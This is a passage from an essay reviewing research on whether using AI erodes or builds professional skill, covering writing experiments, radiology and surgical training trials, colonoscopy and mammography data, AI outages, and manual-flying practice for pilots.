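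*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that software can also adjust a task's difficulty and detect a trainee's recurring errors. A surgeon may finish training without seeing certain catastrophic complications often enough to respond to them reliably. A simulator can present these complications deliberately, but it cannot fully reproduce the emotional pressure or team behaviour of a real emergency.

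Choosing what to practice is harder to automate, because software can correct only what it measures, while a teacher can notice a weakness she has never seen before.

AI can ask a learner for her answer before showing its own, but she has to make the effort to produce it. The chess students with the help button trained under most of Ericsson's other conditions and still learned much less than students without the button. A series of writing experiments suggests that people can sometimes learn without making their own attempt, although the chess result makes that attempt seem indispensable.

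### Learning to write from examples

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught adults to improve cover letters. Everyone spent two minutes revising a badly written letter, then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. In the first experiment, 2,238 people either rewrote another letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, rewrote it alone, or did not practice. Finally, they all revised a new letter without AI.

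People who had practised with the AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on this test than people who had practised alone. That would put an average member of the AI group at about the 65th percentile of the other group. They had also practised for less time (3.7 minutes instead of 4.2), typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. The next day, 87% of the participants took another test, and the gap was just as large (0.41). By then, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised at all.

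In the second experiment, 2,997 participants rewrote a letter by themselves. They returned the next day to improve it with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. On the final unaided test, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the Google group and 0.20 higher than the group with editors.

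In the third experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants only read a letter that the AI had revised. They spent about three minutes less on this stage than people who practised alone, yet they scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the test. They did as well as people who had used the tool themselves. Lira and colleagues conclude that the AI taught mainly by example.

The benefit looks smaller when people judge the letters as employers might. For the main scores, GPT-4o rated how well each letter followed the same five principles that the tool applied. Human raters using those principles broadly agreed with its scores. Other people compared pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview. In the first experiment, letters from the AI group won 54% of these comparisons, and letters from people who had practised alone won 50%. In the second, the AI group and the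 group with editors did equally well.

The participants showed no sign of the overconfidence that worries critics of AI. In the first experiment, people who had practised with AI learned more than the others but thought they had learned about the same amount.

### Whether the result contradicts Ericsson

Ericsson held that people improve by concentrating fully on tasks they cannot yet do reliably. But in these experiments, people learned more when they worked less, and some learned from reading a single letter.

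One could reply that the people who practised alone were hardly practising in Ericsson's sense, since they spent about four minutes on one letter, received one suggestion for improvement and went straight to the test. Ericsson would not have expected this to help much, and it had almost no effect. The comparison with editors is harder to reconcile with his view, because an experienced person corrected each learner's own work. But those learners also received only one round of correction, and the human judges saw no difference between the two groups.

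The skill was also unusually easy to learn from a finished product. A reader can see the principles behind a good cover letter, such as short sentences and a main point that comes first. The answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show the method that produced it, and Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would extend to mathematics or programming. A mammogram with the cancer circled may have much the same limitation, since it shows where the cancer was but not how to search for one.

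It is plausible that examples help beginners most, but the experiments don't directly support this. Someone with no clear idea of a good letter cannot tell what is wrong with her own, so extra effort doesn't help. In Ericsson's terms, an example gives her the start of a mental representation, which she needs before she can correct herself. An expert already has one, and may need to find and fix a personal weakness that no general example addresses. In the experiments, the benefit did not vary with people's initial writing skill, though the volunteers came from a general research website and probably included few professional writers.

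The last reply is that one day is a short time. In Rohrer's experiment on learning the locations of cities, a large advantage after one week mostly disappeared after nine weeks. People also used the writing tool only once, whereas the chess students came to rely on their button more each week.

These replies defend Ericsson's account of how people become experts, which is not about four-minute exercises, but they don't support the simpler belief that anything that saves effort must reduce learning. Effort spent without guidance can be wasted, and learners may gain more from a tool that provides a good model than they lose by making less effort.

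### Support agents during outages

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found signs of similar learning in an ordinary job. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a business software company, some of whom received an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during live chats. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

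The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which gave the researchers an unplanned test of whether agents had learned from it or only worked better while using it. During these outages, agents who had been using the AI finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they first had it. The improvement was small in outages one month after they started using the assistant and larger in outages after three months. It appeared only among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start.

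Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learned by trying the AI's suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. An agent who would never have thought to recap the conversation could find out that it helped. Her previous training had been a brief weekly coaching session, in which a manager might tell her to finish chats faster without explaining how.

The estimates are puzzling, though, because chats shortened less when the AI was working than during outages. With the AI working, they were only 10 to 15% shorter than before its introduction. Agents are unlikely to have become faster because their assistant failed. The chats during outages may have been easier, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare, since outages were rare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They could also measure only the length of the outage chats, not whether the agents solved the customers'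 problems. Agents chose how closely to follow the AI, so those who followed it closely may have been quicker learners anyway.

Any learning probably occurred mostly among beginners. The most skilled agents gained no significant productivity from the assistant, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Yet these agents increasingly followed its suggestions, which the researchers suggest may be over-reliance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment with support agents on Alibaba's shopping platform, also found that customer ratings rose most for the lowest-rated agents. It leaves the effects on long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

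These agents apparently learned from ready-made answers when the Turkish students did not. One possible explanation, suggested in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), is that an agent who revises a reply and watches the customer respond gets useful feedback, while a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Lira's distinction may also matter, because a reader can see most of what makes a customer reply good, as with a cover letter.

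### Radiology residents

Studies of radiology trainees often describe better performance with AI as learning. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents at an Italian hospital score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. The residents scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's scores already on the screen. When AI was available on request, they used it in 70% of cases.

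The residents made smaller errors with the AI and agreed with one another more. Their agreement rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when the AI's scores were always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Savardi and colleagues treat this as evidence of "upskilling" and recommend the tool as a training aid. They also found that residents could resist the AI's larger errors, which is a useful skill. But the experiment had no later test without AI, so the improvement may have lasted only while the residents could see the scores.

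Studies that compare trainees after their training provide better evidence, although they are small. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had trained with a diagnostic program scored 52 on average, those taught in person by an expert scored 54, and those who had studied alone scored 38. The trial was too small to show that the program was as good as the expert, but both clearly did better than self-study.

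*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of medical students that had different results. In one, training with AI improved students' ability to spot hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In the other, students who used AI to learn to read chest X-rays did no better than a control group. They had practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip study, and their AI was less accurate because it had to look for many kinds of abnormality.

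Training can also seem less effective than assistance. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. When they then read with AI, their accuracy immediately rose to 75.8%. A hospital concerned only with its current diagnoses would choose the assistance, but only the studying improved the readers' unaided performance.

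### AI tutors in simulated surgery

A research group at McGill University in Montreal has run three randomised trials of AI as a surgical teacher. Medical students removed simulated brain tumours with an instrument in each hand. They practised in five-minute attempts, then performed a longer, more realistic operation without help. Software scored their technique from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar et al., 2022) compared an AI tutor that gave feedback between attempts with senior surgical residents who watched and taught remotely. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar et al., 2024), the human teachers taught in person and the AI gave spoken instructions during the operation. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented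 Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi et al., 2025) combined AI and human teaching. The AI alerted a resident to each error, and the resident explained it to the student in his own words.

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Score on fifth practice attempt | Score on realistic operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | 70 | AI or remote teacher | AI higher by 0.76 | AI higher by 0.53 |
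| Yilmaz and colleagues | 97 | AI or teacher in the room | AI higher by 0.33 | No significant difference |
| Giglio and colleagues | 87 | AI alone or teacher with AI alerts | Teacher higher by 0.26 | Teacher higher by 0.20 |

The AI's large advantage in the first trial was partly due to the scoring and, as with the cover letters, was clearest when another AI did the marking. The research group's own software marked the students, and the remote teachers did not know what the AI tutor was assessing. The teachers' students scored no better than students who had received no feedback. Experts who did not know how each student had trained also rated videos of the realistic operation. They gave the AI group 4.63 out of 7 and the teachers' group 4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

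In the second trial, the AI was still giving instructions during the fifth attempt, so the AI group's lead on that attempt was in assisted performance. The lead disappeared on the realistic operation, when the AI no longer gave instructions. Expert ratings of the two groups were also close (4.30 and 4.11), although the two raters agreed so poorly that they might have missed a modest difference.

In the third trial, students did better with a human teacher who had the AI's information than with the AI alone. Students who heard a resident read out the AI's exact words also outscored the AI-only group on the fifth attempt, so having a person there may help in itself. But a single resident gave all the personalised teaching and may just have been a good teacher. On a sixth attempt without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly.

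Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. They found that AI tutoring raised expert ratings by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale, which may be too little to matter, and they had low confidence in the result. Students also found the AI's instructions harder to follow while operating. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a trial of 124 students, found no significant difference between an AI tutor and a human one.

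Even an AI tutor that is only about as good as a human teacher could provide a lot of practice, because a hospital can run it in the evening when no surgeon is free to teach. But the McGill students were beginners, and in the last two trials their training and testing took place in one 90-minute session. These trials cannot show whether AI tutoring would make up for the operating time that the residents Beane studied lost to the surgical robot.

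### Side effects on technique

An AI tutor can also change skills it is not designed to teach. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the AI-taught students from the first McGill trial with those who had received no feedback and with 14 neurosurgeons. The tutor had taught only four things: limiting bleeding, pressing gently with the weaker hand, not accelerating that hand sharply, and keeping the two instruments close together. An algorithm had selected these from 270 measures because they best distinguished experts from novices.

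Fifty-two other measures changed among the AI-taught students but not in the comparison group, which had no teaching. The AI-taught students damaged less healthy brain tissue and reached the neurosurgeons' standard for this. But they moved their dominant hand more slowly than the comparison group and removed the tumour less quickly, which took them further from the neurosurgeons' technique. The comparison group became faster at removing the tumour.

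The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine could have seemed to change by chance. The AI-taught students' slower technique may also be less of a fault than it seems. Expert raters judged their movements more economical than the comparison group's, and working slowly may be appropriate for beginners.

Still, the tutor did not measure speed, so it could not distinguish students who were becoming cautious from those who were just becoming slow. A student can meet most of its four criteria by doing everything gingerly. Human teaching also had side effects. In the second McGill trial, students with a teacher in the room began pressing harder with the forceps and putting more healthy tissue at risk. A teacher who saw those measurements could have corrected this, which is a good reason to give teachers the AI's data.

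### Players who train with programs

Chess and Go players have trained for years with programs that no human can beat. A player can go through a game she lost, find the move where the program's evaluation of her position dropped, and work out what she should have played. The chess players Ericsson described did something similar with published master games, but a program can also evaluate positions from a player's own games, which show her particular weaknesses.

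Human Go players have made better and more original decisions since superhuman Go programs appeared, according to research by Shin and colleagues (2023) cited by Lira and colleagues. Elite players reported that the programs had inspired them with solutions they had never seen. Players may not consult a program in serious competition, so the improvement is encouraging evidence about their unaided skill.

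The improvement followed the programs' arrival, but other things may have changed in those years too, and players may have memorised some of the new moves without understanding them. It is also unclear how much weaker players benefit, because they may only be able to copy a surprising move, while an elite player can often work out why it is strong.

As the chess students' help button showed, the same kind of program can interfere with practice if a player sees its move before choosing her own. Competition rules prevent this during a game, and she can still learn from the program afterwards. Most professionals have no such rule. Colonoscopy software marks a polyp while the doctor is still searching, so she gets the program's answer when she would otherwise be practising, unless someone changes when the marks appear.

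## Whether lost skill matters when AI does the work well

A hospital could accept that colonoscopy software takes practice away from its doctors and still see no problem, as long as the doctors find more polyps with it. This is an objection to the fifth premise of the argument about AI, that the work still requires the skill people lose. Patients want the doctor to find any dangerous growths, and they have no reason to care whether she could have done it without the software.

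Requiring experts to keep practicing without AI can harm people. If a radiologist finds more cancers with AI, then each time she switches it off to stay in practice, she risks missing one she would otherwise have found. If she no longer needs the unaided skill, she could also use that time to learn something useful.

### Calculators in school

The pocket calculator is a common precedent. The *EEF Maths Evidence Review* summarises two meta-analyses covering 133 studies, one by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and one by Ellington (2003). On tests without calculators, students who had learned with them calculated about as well as those who had not. The difference was +0.14 standard deviations in the first meta-analysis and −0.02 in the second. On tests that allowed calculators, students who had learned with them did better, by 0.64 and 0.32 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at solving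 problems.

In an earlier version of her analysis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington (2000) found that low-ability students who had used calculators improved at pencil-and-paper work. High-ability students' basic skills did not change.

The main exception was children of about nine or ten, who did worse without calculators if they had learned with them (−0.15 standard deviations, from seven studies). They may still have been learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them. Few of the studies tested students again later, so they provide little evidence of how long the skills lasted.

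The students in these studies mostly kept their skill, so the studies cannot show that losing it would have been harmless. They do show that a tool need not displace practice if teachers keep teaching the skill. In one project in England, teachers taught children mental methods and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. These children used calculators less often than other children.

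Other tools may have done more harm. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, though most drivers would probably still choose the GPS. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to work out what to calculate and why. Generative AI can do that thinking too, so Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that its effects might differ from a calculator's, but so far there is little evidence for this.

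### From open surgery to keyhole surgery

Surgery offers a closer precedent, because a skill did become less necessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes how Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, used to worry about younger colleagues trained in robotic and keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts. He feared that if something went wrong, they would not know how to open the abdomen and fix it. But 15 or 20 years later, the technology had improved enough that surgeons could handle many of these complications without opening the patient up.

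Chehade was speaking from memory and gave no figures on complications. Chehade also said only "many," and the old skill still matters in some operations, such as the emergencies that worried Beane. Before the technology caught up, patients with complications depended on surgeons who could still operate the old way, so losing a skill too early can be dangerous even if it eventually becomes obsolete.

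Keyhole surgeons also replaced one demanding skill with another. A doctor who hands a diagnosis to AI may not acquire anything comparable in return.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large randomised trial provides better evidence for the objection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

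Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the difference in detection suggests. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. These counts and the detection rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, which is 76 more, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have caught, and some might never have caused harm.

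The trial also can't show that unaided skill is unnecessary, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, when most radiologists had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. The 80.5% therefore reflects both good software and the skill radiologists had built before using it. Radiologists who train with AI from the beginning might do better or worse.

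### What AI can do without a doctor

AI working alone now outperforms doctors on some diagnostic tasks. In October 2026, *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of doctors. The system and the doctors each started with limited information about a patient and could ask questions or order tests before giving a diagnosis (ICT&health, *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis*, 2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians who could consult reference materials averaged 36.1%. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

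The comparison favoured the AI in one respect. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays the criticism that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such difficult cases. The patients were also simulated, and another AI system supplied the information from their records. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. But published comparisons may understate what AI can do, because they often test old models. Tanner describes a Harvard-led study from 2026 in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage and other tasks.

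The objection is therefore serious for diagnosis. To answer it, defenders of human skill have to show that people still need the skill even if AI is better on average.

### When the AI is unavailable

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at nearly the same time on the morning of 3 September 2026, Xinhua reported in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). One ChatGPT fault lasted about half an hour, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but rarely affect all three services at once.

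Short outages are a weak reason to maintain a skill. Even if AI were unavailable for three and a half hours every month, that would total only 42 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time, and most screening mammograms can wait a few hours. Unaided skill matters more for work that cannot wait, such as an operation already under way, and during outages that last for days.

Unaided skill may not be enough when AI is unavailable. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), Ellen Sun, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, warns that radiology is particularly vulnerable to downtime because it depends so heavily on digital systems. If a cyberattack disables the imaging system as well as the AI, even a highly skilled radiologist will have no images to read.

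*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports an online survey in which only 15.3% of respondents expected a high impact on their work if AI and apps were unavailable. The others may be too confident, since people tend to underestimate how much their skills have faded.

More accurate AI would not prevent outages, and it might make them more harmful if people practised even less. Backup systems would help if they did not fail for the same reason as the main system. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers, mentions an outage at the internet company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT and other services in November 2025. A hospital with two AI suppliers could lose both if both suppliers relied on the same company.

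### How often the AI has to be on

A doctor may also work without AI because she dislikes the alerts or has moved to a hospital that never bought it. If using AI makes her worse without it, its overall effect depends on how often she has it.

Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 colonoscopy trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8.0 percentage points. In the Polish study, doctors' unaided rate fell by 6.0 points after they began using AI, though changes in patients or workload probably explain a good part of that. Suppose that both figures apply to the same doctors and that AI is on in a share *p* of their colonoscopies. Compared with the time before AI, their average detection rate changes by

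8.0*p* − 6.0(1 − *p*) = 14.0*p* − 6.0 percentage points.

Detection rises overall only if AI is on in more than about 43% of colonoscopies (*p* > 6.0 ÷ 14.0). It falls by 2.5 points if AI is on in a quarter of them and rises by 4.5 points if AI is on in three-quarters. The threshold is uncertain even on these assumptions. It is 17% if the Polish decline was 1.6 points and 57% if it was 10.5 points, the two ends of the confidence interval.

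The two figures cannot strictly be combined, and the formula gives the wrong result for the Polish data. AI was on in about 53% of the later colonoscopies there, so by the formula detection should have risen by about 1.4 percentage points. It fell by 4.4 points, from 28.4% to 24.0%.

One problem is that the Polish doctors started from a lower rate than the doctors in the trials. The trials found a relative gain of 21%, which would add only 6.0 points to a rate of 28.4%. Another is that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups may already have lost skill by using AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. The formula also assumes that lost skill has no effect while the AI is on, which is doubtful because the doctor still has to steer the camera. Each of these changes the threshold:

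| Assumption | Change with AI on | Change with AI off | Share of procedures needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both published figures apply | +8.0 | −6.0 | 43% |
| AI adds 21% to the original Polish rate | +6.0 | −6.0 | 50% |
| Doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost 6.0 points | +2.0 | −6.0 | 75% |
| AI adds 21% to the reduced Polish rate | −1.3 | −6.0 | Cannot break even |

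In the last row, a hospital's doctors would find adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the hospital introduced AI. Afterward, they would find them in 27.1% with AI and 22.4% without it. If the hospital compared only the two later rates, the AI would seem to be a clear success. The hospital would need its old records to see that detection had fallen.

A higher detection rate may also matter less to patients than it seems. In 22 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate for advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using the software, because the evidence about its long-term effects on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

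### Unfamiliar cases

AI systems learn from existing data, so they may fail when something appears that nobody has described, such as a new virus with unexpected symptoms. A rare case may still involve a known disease. The journal cases that MAI-DxO diagnosed were chosen for their difficulty, but doctors had usually described the diseases before.

Human skill helps here only if people do better than the AI, and doctors facing a new disease may also be guessing. Margondai and colleagues suggest that people have an advantage because they can learn from far fewer examples. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. A skilled doctor might notice a pattern after five patients with a new illness, before anyone has enough data to train a system on it. But she could also describe the five patients to an AI and ask what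 they have in common.

Improvements in AI have already weakened this reply. Margondai and colleagues describe GAIA, a set of questions that were simple for people but hard for AI. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15%. AI systems have since improved substantially on it, and Margondai and colleagues note that the human advantage has been shrinking from one test to the next. Test questions are much more clearly defined than patients' problems, but a training programme that assumes AI cannot handle new problems would be risky.

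### Recognising the AI's errors

People also need skill to notice when the AI is wrong. In Taib and colleagues' test, British radiologists using AI missed many cancers that the AI had missed, although they had found most of those cancers when working without it. If their unaided skill had been poor, they would have been even less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

Whether checking helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a radiologist catches 60% of an AI's errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 90 of 100 scans right, she corrects 6 errors and introduces about 2, so checking helps. If it gets 99 right, she corrects 0.6 errors on average and introduces about 2, so checking does more harm than good. Checking would then help only if she wrongly overruled less than about 0.6% of the correct answers.

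As AI improves, ordinary skill therefore becomes less useful for checking its work, though exceptional skill may stay useful for longer. In the example, all mistakes count equally, but some are more serious than others. If she catches missed cancers but adds unnecessary follow-up scans, her checking may still be worthwhile.

A hospital also has to know how accurate its AI is, and whether the accuracy changes after a software update or when it buys a new scanner. Biopsy results can answer part of this. For the rest, the hospital needs some experts who can judge difficult cases without the AI, but it may not need every doctor to have that skill.

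### Extending the field

Somebody has to devise new treatments, identify new diseases and decide what the right answer is when experts disagree. Only a small part of a profession does this work, but nobody can reliably pick out those people at the start of their training. A profession that wants a few outstanding experts therefore probably has to train many more people well enough that they could become one.

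This reply would be weaker if AI could extend a field by itself, and AI has already produced new results in mathematics. Medicine may change more slowly because new treatments have to be tested on patients, which takes time however good the idea is.

Professions can also give up on human skill too soon. In Tanner's article, Theo Zanos of the American hospital group Northwell Health recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicting a decade ago that AI would soon displace radiologists. Zanos says the shortage of radiologists is now greater than ever. Hinton may yet be right, but radiologists take years to train, so a country that had stopped training them on his advice could not have replaced them quickly.

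### What skill is worth to the person who has it

A professional may have reasons to keep a skill even if her patients or clients no longer benefit from it. With the skill, she can take a job where the AI isn't available, and she has some basis for disagreeing with the AI when she does use it. She also remains responsible for her decisions, and may be uncomfortable with that if she can't judge them herself. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the meeting Tanner reported on that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

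People can also enjoy being good at something. Chess players keep studying even though no human can beat the best programs, and many of the students who trained with a help button said they would rather train without tips. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which 54 people wrote essays, and those who used a language model felt the least ownership of their essays. The study was small and other researchers have criticised its analysis, so it is only weak evidence that people lose some satisfaction when AI does the work.

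These benefits vary from person to person. A doctor may be glad never to write another discharge summary but mind very much if she can no longer diagnose patients. Someone close to retirement has less use for a skill than someone with thirty years of work ahead.

The comparison with chess has an important limit, because a doctor who works unaided for her own satisfaction may put a patient at risk, while a chess player who does the same harms nobody else. The doctor's interest in keeping her skill is a good reason to practise on old scans or in a simulator, but a much weaker reason to switch off an AI that would help the patient in front of her.

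## How professionals can keep their skill while using AI

Nobody has time to keep practising everything that AI can take over, so a profession first has to decide which skills are worth practising. According to Tanner, Eric Poon of Duke Health regards this decision as part of his job. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes that doctors in training make the decision task by task. AI might do one task for the trainee and only support the trainee's own judgement on another. Human experts would teach the tasks that are off limits to AI, either because they need human judgement or because trainees would lose too much by handing them over.

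The scheme is a proposal, and it relies on trainees knowing what they can already do. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. A supervisor may therefore have to judge what each trainee can already do.

For the skills a profession wants to keep, Ericsson's conditions suggest five measures:

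| Measure | Conditions it can supply | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Own effort, repetition | Comparisons of airline pilots; conflicting colonoscopy studies |
| A first attempt before the AI's answer | Own effort, quick feedback | A randomised trial with chess students |
| Alerts that leave the decision open | Own effort on part of the task | Proposals; the chess trial, in which every student had such alerts |
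| Simulation and refresher training | All six, if a teacher chooses the cases | Training trials, mostly with beginners; pilots who rehearsed emergencies |
| Feedback on unaided results | Feedback, and a goal for further practice | General research on learning |

None of this evidence comes from a trial that assigned one of these measures to experts who use AI, then tested their skill without it years later.

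### Regular work without AI

The simplest measure is to do some of the work by hand. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* followed 42 radiation-oncology staff for a year. One specialist planned at least one case a week without the AI system RadPlan and called this "sharpening the blade". A doctor outlined tumours and organs by hand once a week, and recorded the session as quality assurance for the AI. After three instant approvals in a row, another doctor reviewed a case with the AI off. A physicist had his team guess RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee.

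These were the habits of a minority, not hospital policy, and the researchers did not measure whether they preserved anyone's skill. The only check on skill was an informal one during a workshop, when a couple of staff made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to.

When one participant argued for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But doing one case a week by hand gives up little of that gain. If someone plans ten cases a week and each takes 15% less time with AI, doing one of them by hand still leaves her spending 13.5% less time overall.

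Reg$ular work without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors regularly worked without it and their detection rate still fell, though perhaps for other reasons. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI, and their performance did not decline. A doctor who sees her usual patients with the AI off has to make the effort herself, but without a goal and feedback she is doing routine work rather than deliberate practice.

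People's attitudes to AI may affect how much they practise. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported more productivity and satisfaction. Writers who strongly held both views reported high productivity as well as skill maintenance, but were less satisfied than those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show whose skills lasted.

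### Manual flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised airlines since 2013 to let pilots practise flying by hand. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) based this advice on an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors. Constant use of the autopilot did not reinforce pilots' manual skills and could leave them less able to recover quickly if the aircraft got into trouble. A year later, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' navigation had suffered more than their handling.

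The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. The captain decides case by case, after considering factors such as weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

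By then the FAA had added several manual manoeuvres to its required training, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Losing those readings had brought nearly all of Casner's pilots close to a stall. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the non-binding advice on everyday flying and warns that policies requiring too much automation may weaken pilots' manual skills.

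The best support for the advice comes from *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, but the two groups also fly different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school, and Krampe found much the same among older pianists.

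Much less is known about whether the advice has changed what pilots do. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines were giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One airline restricted hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

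Pilots still seem to get little manual practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight at three large airlines. According to EASA, the European regulator, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible at lower altitudes. In a survey of just over 20 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30% admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency.

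Fear of being flagged is one reason pilots do not practise flying by hand. Airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations, which are more likely when pilots fly manually. Comments in the survey that Halldale describes suggest that pilots avoid manual flying so as not to look like "the bad guys", and that the least experienced pilots practise least. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate larger deviations during practice. Doctors asked to work without AI could be just as reluctant if their hospital then compared their detection rates with everyone else's.

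### A first attempt before the AI's answer

A professional can also practise on her ordinary cases by committing to an answer before she sees the AI's. In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus recommends this to everyone: "Do the work first, consult AI second." The patient still benefits from the AI, because the doctor sees its answer before she makes her final decision.

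The main drawback is the extra time. A radiologist who reads 60 mammograms a day and takes 20 seconds to record a first judgement on each spends 20 minutes a day recording them. If the software asked for a first judgement on only ten of them, chosen at random, she would spend just over three minutes.

The chess trial supports this measure, since students who could reveal the best move before choosing their own improved about half as much as those who could not. But an expert may need less practice to keep a skill than a student needs to gain it. Some medical schools already teach the habit. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia, has written guidance telling students to think first and then check with AI. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has her students solve problems with their laptops closed.

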